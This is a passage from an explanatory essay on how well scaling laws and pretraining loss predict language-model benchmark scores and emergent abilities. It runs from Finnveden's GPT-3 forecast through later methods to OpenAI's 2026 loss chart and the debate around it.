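Here $N$ and $D$ are again parameters and tokens, and $N_c$ and $D_c$ are fitted constants. For any target loss $L$, some combination of $N$ and $D$ minimises the compute, $6ND$. Along these combinations, data grows as $N^{0.74}$ and compute grows as $L^{-23}$, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by slightly under 10%, compared with 11% under the compute law.

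On HellaSwag, for example, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.2 nats, by Finnveden's reading, and a rescaled score of 0.40, taking 100% as the maximum. GPT-3 has a loss of about 1.73 nats and a rescaled score of 0.72. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.95 at a loss of 1.46 nats, while an S-curve through them reaches it at 1.22. By the formula above, a loss of 1.22 takes about 60 times as much compute as a loss of 1.46.

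### The forecast and its assumptions

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal scores on GPT-3's benchmarks would take at least about three orders of magnitude more compute, costing around $1 billion. If developers simply kept enlarging the same kind of model, they would more likely than not reach those scores after an increase of five to six orders of magnitude, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Likely software improvements, weighed against possible data shortages, would reduce that increase by perhaps one order of magnitude.

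With Kaplan and colleagues' constants, a model with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more compute than GPT-3 would have a loss between 1.0 and 0.9 nats. This is close to Branwen's guess for human-level prediction and may be lower than any model could reach. Finnveden had anticipated that the loss might flatten, but expected benchmark scores to keep improving with compute even then, because they would follow the part of the loss that a model could still remove.

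The forecast depends on the assumption that models with the same loss will get the same benchmark scores. Finnveden pointed out that the method fails if small models trained on a lot of text do systematically better or worse on the benchmarks than large models with the same loss trained on little text.

This assumption has held up when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss on a given mix of data have similar abilities, whatever their size, length of training or even architecture. The curve from loss to score varies greatly from task to task, though, and a lower loss doesn't always bring a higher score. Comparisons between models with different training are much less reliable. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families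 by their loss on web pages and by their scores on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Finnveden had good reason to make the assumption for GPT-3's eight models, which had learned from one mix of text, but applying the same curve to later models from other developers was riskier.

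Finnveden also doubted that the benchmarks tracked useful work. Models often beat a test surprisingly early by exploiting statistical regularities that its makers hadn't noticed. Many test makers had responded by keeping only the questions that a current model got wrong, which makes it unclear what a high score on the remaining questions means. Finnveden would have been more impressed by one model that reached human level on almost all the tests with at most a hundred examples of each. Finnveden thought such a model could be adapted quite easily to customer service, routine assistant work and parts of research assistance, but probably not to most of the economy. To get from there to human-level AI, Finnveden borrowed a further assumption, about effective horizon length, from a draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

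### How the forecast fared

Finnveden checked the curves against new models twice. The first check, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), covered PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. The second, in May 2023, covered Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Average | Above the trend | Below the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
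| PaLM | 8 times | On trend | SuperGLUE | Sentence completion, pronoun resolution, question answering |
| PaLM 2 | About 23 times | On trend | Much as for PaLM | Much as for PaLM |
| GPT-4 | About 64 times | On trend | ARC (school science) | WinoGrande (pronoun resolution), DROP (reading and arithmetic) |

Three average scores in a row matched the trend, which is a good record for this kind of forecast, but the tests were weaker than they appear. Google hadn't published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and data, using the same 2020 scaling law that the forecast relied on. The figures for PaLM 2's size and training data came from a press leak, and the figure for GPT-4's compute came from an outside estimate. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks, and Finnveden described those four as almost saturated. Developers had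 also improved their methods since 2020, so a model that only matched the old trend for its compute arguably did slightly worse than expected.

Finnveden noted that Chinchilla's more efficient balance of model size and data should bring a given score sooner, but its losses weren't comparable with those of 2020. The 2023 update therefore used estimates of the reducible loss, the part above Chinchilla's fitted constant. Finnveden estimated from the new curves that an average score of 90% would take about one order of magnitude more compute than the models of the day, and 95% about three. Defining "near-optimal" as 95% rather than 90% therefore raises the compute estimate by a factor of about a hundred.

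Developers have since passed the first of the 2020 thresholds. GPT-6 Astra used about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. Adjusting for better data and model designs, using the factor from Patel and Han's small experiments, raises that to the equivalent of about 140,000 times. This is just over five orders of magnitude, the level at which Finnveden thought near-optimal benchmark scores were becoming more likely than not.

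Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reports similar regularity in a larger set of results, covering 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall performance on MMLU and BIG-Bench, another large collection of tests, followed a fairly smooth S-curve. As with GPT-3, the smooth curve is for an average over many tasks.

### Predicting in two steps

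Forecasters who care about one task need a more specific measure than average loss. They can instead use the loss on the task itself, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answers. Task loss can show progress long before the benchmark score does. For example, if a small model gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand and a larger one gives it one in a hundred, both will nearly always answer wrongly, so their accuracy is about the same, but the task loss has fallen from 6.9 nats to 4.6.

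In a related forecast, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used compute to directly predict the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes smoothly even while most attempts fail. OpenAI excluded the hardest problems because this logarithm can't be estimated for problems the small models never solve.

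In 2024, Meta predicted benchmark scores for its Llama 3 models in two steps. One fit related compute to the loss on the correct answers of ARC, and the other related that loss to accuracy. The forecast extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude of compute and slightly underestimated the largest model's accuracy. The same year, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI reduced the compute needed for the procedure with a "model ladder", a series of small models that together used about 1% of the target's compute. For targets of 7 and 13 billion parameters, their predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. On four others, the average error was about seven points.

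The usual equations, with $C$ for compute and $L$ for the loss used as the intermediate step, are

$$L(C) = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = f + \frac{c - f}{1 + e^{\,k(L - L_0)}}$$

The first has the same shape as the scaling laws for text. The second is an S-curve that rises from the chance level $f$ to a ceiling $c$ as the loss falls past $L_0$. Developers now routinely use this method to choose between options before a large training run. For example, *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses it, with general validation loss as the intermediate step, to compare training datasets without training a full-sized model on each.

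An error in the first equation or a poor choice of loss carries over into the second equation. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives this as a reason to predict accuracy directly from compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) objects to versions that use one average loss for every task, because they assume that this average contains everything relevant to all of them. It proposes training a network to predict future scores from the model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens.

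Post-training can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the score that developers can reach from a given amount of pretraining compute with the post-training methods available at the time. They fit an S-curve near the top of the observed scores instead of through the middle, using about 5,000 existing evaluation results and 2,000 new ones, and study how stable the curve is as methods change.

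### Hard tests and small models

All these methods work poorly when the small models score close to zero, which is common on hard tests. Benchmark scores can be much harder to forecast than loss, as they were for Delphi, a family of open models from the Marin project. The largest took 10^23 operations to train. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers forecast its loss in advance to within 0.2%, using runs with 300 times less compute. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, was much harder to predict. The Delphi models below 10^22 operations got between 0.5% and 2% of the problems right, and the largest got 25.9%. An S-curve fitted to the scores of the models up to 10^22 operations underestimated the largest model's score by 12 points.

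To get a usable signal from weak models, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the tests easier by controlled amounts. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. More help raised accuracy smoothly, in much the same way as more compute, so one curve could describe both:

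$$\text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

Here $H$ is the amount of help, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the $\beta$s are fitted coefficients. The full version also has an adjustable floor and ceiling. Small models that fail the original test still score well above zero with enough help, and those scores determine the curve. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for a larger model working alone.

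With the third kind of help, this method was fitted only to models trained with up to 10^20 operations. It predicted the GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model, trained with a thousand times more compute, to within 3 points. The ordinary curve, fitted to the same models, predicted a score 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests (GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam), hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary method used the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and predicted almost 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%.

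Some of the remaining error comes from chance differences between training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues' average error on Delphi was 10.2 points with a single run at each level of compute, and 3.3 points with several runs at most levels. They also tested the method on models that already existed, and only Delphi was a series of models trained on one recipe at increasing levels of compute, so it is hard to say how well the method would do in a real forecast.

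Patel and colleagues instead measured how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution. Some of their measures give extra weight to rare tokens or to points where the model is unsure. A combination of 80 such measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with test scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on web pages. Their approach also roughly halved the error of existing methods in forecasting a model's later scores from earlier points in its training, over an 18-fold range of compute.

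These methods are much better than anything available in 2020, when Finnveden had to extrapolate across three to six orders of magnitude from eight models. But the hints require a worked solution to every problem, and Patel and colleagues' measures require an expert's attempt, so neither method can forecast when a model will first do something that nobody yet knows how to do.

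## Why smooth loss can hide uneven abilities

Delphi's developers forecast its loss to within 0.2%, but a curve fitted to the smaller models missed its score on school mathematics by 12 points. The loss is an average over every token in a large body of text. A test score depends on far fewer tokens, and often only a perfect answer earns credit. Either difference can make an ability appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, as the scaling law predicts.

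### Rare tokens in a large average

Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000. As a model learns it, the loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0.5, which means the typical probability of the right token rises from 5% to 61%. The model has gone from usually failing to usually succeeding, but the average loss has changed by only

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times (3 - 0.5) = 0.00025 \text{ nats.}$$

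Learning a new ability might lower a model's loss by only about 0.00025 nats. On the GPT-3 curve, 0.3% more training compute has the same effect. An error of 0.2% in a loss of 1.73 nats is about 14 times larger, so even a forecast as good as Delphi's isn't precise enough to predict whether the next model will have the ability. Doubling GPT-3's compute lowers the predicted loss by 0.057 nats. The model could achieve that drop by learning more than 200 abilities of this size, or by learning none of them and getting slightly better at everything else.

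In a 2021 LessWrong discussion, one participant who had charted the best results on the Penn Treebank judged GPT-3 to be only a year or two ahead of the trend. Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its Penn Treebank perplexity. Nobody could have known from the numbers alone that a model at 0.80 bits per character would be useful while one at 0.90 would be largely useless.

Branwen imagined questioning a forecaster who extrapolates perplexity. The forecaster could extend the curve, but could not say at what loss a model could break into computers, at what size it would start learning from examples in its prompt, or which ability would come after programming. Branwen suspected that the curve is smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of S-curves for individual abilities, each with its own plateau and breakthrough.

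The participant with the chart objected that researchers do study how perplexity relates to tasks, and pointed to the nearly straight line for Google's Meena chatbot. This participant thought sharp jumps would probably be the exception, and found it a little suspicious that the quantities said to jump were the hard ones to measure. Someone else answered that arithmetic is easy to measure and had jumped, though perhaps because of the gaps in size between models. If each new model is far larger than the last, a score can go from the bottom of an S-curve to halfway up in one release, even if it would have risen gradually through the sizes in between.

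Another participant wanted something like a chart of Go ratings, on which a horizontal line marks the level of human professionals. Extending the programs' ratings to that line gives a date when they will start to beat professionals. The loss curve has no such lines for the abilities people care about. A defender of the curve compared it to Moore's law, which didn't predict the iPhone but gave people good reason to expect more surprises from cheaper transistors. That is a fair reason to take the curve seriously, but it doesn't help anyone predict when a particular ability will arrive.

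### A smooth curve made of separate skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed a mathematical version of the idea that many jumps add up to a smooth curve. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of tokens for which the $k$-th quantum is useful follows a power law:

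$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

In the simplest version, each quantum, or discrete skill, lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. After a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, its excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the rest, which shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss is also a power law in model size, with exponent $\alpha$, so it falls smoothly even though no single skill improves gradually.

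"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" (2023) tests whether loss can fall smoothly when individual abilities appear abruptly, using an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network sees 100 bits and must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The three bits differ between subtasks, and some subtasks come up much more often than others. The average loss fell roughly as a power law as the networks or the training data grew. On each subtask, though, the networks failed below a certain scale and succeeded above it.

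The task was built to have this structure, so it shows only that the mechanism can work. Michaud and colleagues also looked at real text, measuring the loss of the open Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size. More typically it fell at several sizes, and they suggest this is because most tokens draw on many quanta. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the abrupt drops could be noise. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from first principles, but its model suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

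In the Pythia measurements, losses near zero are by far the most common, but they add little to the average. Most of the average comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right token a probability between about one in 30 and one in 1,000. The average therefore depends mainly on the tokens the model predicts worst, including some that nobody could have predicted.

If the theory is right, a forecaster could estimate when a skill will appear from how often that skill helps predict the training text. With the Pythia exponent of 0.083, a skill that is useful a tenth as often needs a model about 8.4 times larger. But the skills are hard to identify. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the model's parameters in training, and found groups that matched skills such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with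 a slope of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They used only tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted confidently, so the method finds skills a model already has rather than those it will gain next.

### Answers that must be completely right

Scoring can produce a jump in test results even if the model improves steadily on every token of the answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the test gives credit only if all ten are right, and mistakes are independent. Raising the accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the score from 11% to 60%. With longer answers, the score stays near zero until accuracy per token is higher, then climbs more steeply.

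| Accuracy per token | 5-token answers right | 10-token answers right | 100-token answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | almost none |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

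| Ability | First seen in | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Beating chance on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
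| Beating chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows that failure at one scale doesn't rule out success at a larger one. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute. The scale needed to beat chance also varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not.

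In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If $\ell$ is the loss per token on the correct answer and $K$ is the answer's length, the score is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{K} = e^{-K\ell}$$

where $p$ is the probability of getting one token right. A smooth fall in $\ell$ can therefore look like a jump in accuracy. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. A model that gives the right option 24% and a wrong one 26% gets nothing, and a small shift between the two earns full credit.

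"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. When GPT-3 models did two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the share of correct answers rose sharply with model size. The improvement was smooth when the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make each one right. With many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice, though this is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics anyway. The paper also produced apparently emergent abilities in image networks by using a strict enough metric.

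This argument is convincing for arithmetic, but it is of limited help to forecasters. It depends on the loss on the answer's own tokens changing smoothly, and the scaling laws predict only the average loss over all text. Measuring a weak model's score more finely can also be impractical. A model with an accuracy of 0.3 per token gets a ten-token answer right about once in 170,000 attempts.

Wei and colleagues had already examined the role of metrics on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answers improved in small models while the scores stayed near chance. They thought the choice of metric was at best part of the explanation for emergence, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks and the smoother measure didn't let them predict the scale at which this would happen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that people may identify the smooth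 metric only after seeing the jump, and that they often care about the all-or-nothing metric itself. For example, a user who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits right.

### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found some jumps in ability that remain under a continuous measure, so the choice of metric can't explain all of them. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in both languages), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then began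 to improve.

They repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but that doesn't prove the models had learned anything about the questions. A model that gives 25% to each of four options scores 0.75, and one that starts out confidently wrong can approach that score just by becoming less confident. This matters because Schaeffer and colleagues had used smoother Brier scores as evidence that LaMDA's jumps came from the metric.

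The evidence is weaker for the mathematics problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match. The threshold of 2.2 nats applies only to their text and tokenizer, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 1.73. A developer who knows the threshold can predict when a model trained on the same data will cross it, but can't find the threshold by testing only models that are still above it. Du and colleagues say that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

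Chance may also affect when an ability appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models' results on longer sums fell into clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average. The clusters remained when performance was measured with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. A single large training run might therefore gain or miss an ability partly by luck. It is uncertain how far these results from addition apply to general language models.

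Gradual changes inside a network can produce abrupt jumps in performance. In the experiments in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly built up useful internal features while still failing the task, then suddenly mastered it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

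### Equal loss with different skills

Even if a forecaster knows the loss at which one model gained an ability, another model may reach that loss without gaining it. For example, one model might always rank the right token first and give it a probability of 0.4. Another might give the right token 0.9 in two-thirds of cases and 0.08 in the rest, where it ranks a wrong token first. Both have a loss of about 0.9 nats. If each always outputs its top-ranked token, the first gets every ten-token answer right and the second gets fewer than 2% right. The example is extreme, because ordinary training would soon raise the probability the first model gives the right token.

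Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) produced such differences in experiments reported in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text. Because they knew the rules that generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 nats in the main case. They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations to identify hidden grammatical features. The table compares two networks with the same architecture and a hypothetical perfect predictor, which stores only the correct probabilities.

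| Model | Loss, in nats | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm the tasks without raising the loss | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Perfect predictor | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The perfect predictor did worst, which fits poorly with the idea that good prediction is all that matters. But the test measured how easily a classifier could read features from a model's representations, not what the model could write. Training for longer after the loss had levelled off and using a larger model also improved scores without lowering the loss. On three kinds of artificial text, larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.

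Liu and colleagues link these gains to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Randomness in ordinary training pushes a network towards flatter solutions even after the loss stops improving, and networks with flatter solutions did better on the tasks.

Du and colleagues replied that this applies only near the minimum loss, and that language models were still far from it. They also tested their own models by prompting them, without further training on the tasks. The reply still looks reasonable. Kimi-K2-Base is one of the models closest to its estimated minimum, and its remaining gap is estimated at roughly 0.13 nats per token, while the ordinary network in the table was within 0.008 of its minimum.

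Architecture matters too. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Tay and colleagues that narrow, deep networks did better on tasks than wide, shallow ones with the same loss. When models are trained on different data, how their losses compare also depends on the text used to measure them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve of score against loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked much better when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

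Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, divide the loss into three parts. One depends only on where the right token ranks among the model's guesses, and the other two depend on the probabilities the model assigns. Across 32 models, only the ranking part followed a dependable power law. For the GPT-2 models on code, a power law explained 93% of the variation in the ranking part and 7% of the variation in the loss. For all the models together on Wikipedia, the figures were 86% and 84%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the loss curve flattens at large scale because the ranking part becomes a smaller share of the total, but the unpredictability of text would also flatten it.

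### How often scores follow a regular curve

Lourie and colleagues also checked how often task scores follow a simple curve as loss falls. The scores did so on 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied noisily, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

The relationship between loss and task scores could also change with the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in another that offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but showed a trend in the other, which covered a wider range of losses. Some of the irregular 61% of tasks might therefore look regular over a wider range. Lourie and colleagues used models from only two projects and limit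 their conclusion to current practice.

Several later papers found task performance more predictable than this suggests. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that, for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute. The score-predicting network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, by Hu, Lourie, Cho and two co-authors, had an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to the loss. The network was clearly more accurate, though the S-curves' error was not very large.

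*Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) accepts that careful metrics can't remove all the irregularity, and relies instead on the finding that models with equal loss on the same data have matching abilities. This is compatible with the findings of Lourie and colleagues, because two models can fall on the same point of a curve even if the curve is jagged. A developer can use this match to replace one model with a cheaper one of equal loss, but forecasting abilities at a loss no model has reached still requires knowing the shape of the curve beyond the last point.

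### Two readings of diminishing returns

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the 2020 curves look better than they are because their logarithmic axes hide how fast the required compute grows. He defines accuracy as one divided by loss, so the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy. He points out that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew that fast. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed at each level of accuracy, but in his view they don't change how steeply it rises. Ord therefore considers the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

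The arithmetic is right, but Ord measures accuracy by the reciprocal of the loss, which is a poor guide to ability. The published Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.94 nats for Chinchilla and a lowest possible loss of 1.69. A perfect predictor would be only 15% more accurate than Chinchilla on Ord's measure, but that figure is little help in judging how much their abilities would differ.

Conversely, small drops in loss can bring large gains in ability, as Branwen argued about the last fractions of a bit. For an answer of 100 tokens, raising the accuracy per token from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss on those tokens by only 0.009 nats, but it raises the share of perfect answers from 37% to 90%. The same drop in loss on tokens that don't affect any answer would not change the score.

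Both readings can be true, since one concerns the compute needed to lower the loss and the other how valuable a lower loss is. In the Forethought essay, Ord accepts that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures, and that financial returns might even grow faster than the resources spent. Branwen's imaginary forecaster of 2021 could work out how much compute the next reduction of 0.01 bits per character would take, but had no idea how much economic value it would bring.

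## Loss levels and abilities in frontier models

Branwen's forecaster had a loss curve that didn't show at what loss particular abilities would appear. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a loss curve for OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards and described what models could do at several loss levels. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, who had led the January 2020 scaling paper, replied with Anthropic's curve. These records are the most direct evidence of how loss relates to ability in the largest models, because each company tested its own successive models on its own code.

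### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI tests its base models, which have been pretrained on text but have had no post-training, on a fixed sample of the company's code. Public text tends to leak into training data, and a model that has memorised a test gets a low loss without having learned anything general. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation with that model's developers, one of them calls the internal codebase the best held-out text the team has found. They joked that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

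Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is the loss in nats per token. The table adds the corresponding perplexities.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | New abilities in areas such as cybersecurity |
| Near 0.76 | 2.1 | Major mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, still expected |

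These losses are far below GPT-3's 1.73 nats partly because code is more repetitive than web pages, so they can't be compared directly with the 2020 curve. The losses differ little from row to row. A model would match GPT-4's loss by giving the right token a probability of 40% every time, and would reach 0.76 with a probability of 47%. Between those two losses, OpenAI's models went from passing exams to producing new mathematics.

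Pachocki has a theory of why such small differences matter. A predictor is also a compressor, since a token given probability $p$ can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in AI harness intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. This is close to Branwen's pretraining thesis, but Pachocki has access to the measurements. If the theory is right, the loss should be a good guide to how capable a company's models can become.

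### Which pairings anyone predicted

The best-known response to the chart came from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

That seems right for cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki published the loss levels after the models had shown the abilities, and the forecasts made in 2020 contain nothing comparable. The loss was more predictable than the abilities. GPT-4.5's developers said that they could forecast it, and that a lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways", but this doesn't predict which abilities will improve.

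The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is different because Pachocki gave it in advance, but it will be hard to score unless somebody first lists the tasks that count as transformative. It is also extrapolated from very few data points, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 achieves 44% of the remaining possible improvement if that minimum is 0.60, but only 15% if it is 0.30.

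Inferring an ability from the loss is also difficult because the models with losses below 0.80 are OpenAI's newest. They therefore had the latest post-training and could reason for longest before answering. No published experiment has given a base model with a loss of 0.76 the post-training of 2023 and then tested whether it could write a proof. The low loss may well have been necessary for the mathematics, but the available evidence can't establish that, let alone that 0.76 was the level required.

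### The bend in the curve

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rearranged the same data by date. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal one. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The slower early trend, 0.022 a year, is an average of one steep drop in loss and a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most about a year apart. At the average rate, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. Mowshowitz points out that loss then hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, with the much larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. The recent rate is therefore less unusual compared with the early drop than with the average.

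Part of the plateau might come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens covered 5% more code on average, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of about 0.955 instead of 0.91, and a real improvement of 5% would look like no improvement. The 2024 change could make the years before the 2026 bend look flatter than they were, but it wouldn't produce the bend itself. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the whole shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small.

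*gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation than a general acceleration of AI research. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before it produced a model code-named Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more computing power than its last successful pretraining run had used. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and the base of GPT-6.2. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so there was time for a few increases in scale, perhaps overlapping. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

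The timing fits, though the explanation depends on one executive's description and some guesses about which models share a base. The dispute matters because the two explanations lead to different forecasts. A backlog can only be used up once, so if gw is right, the best guide to the next few years may be the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.15 nats in a little over three and a half years. The table shows how long it would take at each rate to get from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range.

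| Assumed rate | Nats a year | Time from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend before February 2026 | 0.022 | 3.2 years |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.042 | 1.7 years |
| METR's trend since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months |

A chart of loss against compute would help to decide between them. Raschka (2026) asks for one in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI hasn't published one, but a rough version is possible. GPT-4.5's developers describe each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase in compute. If GPT-4.5 was half a step, or about ten times GPT-4's compute, the exponent from the 2020 GPT-3 curve predicts a loss of 0.81. The actual loss was about 0.876, well above the prediction.

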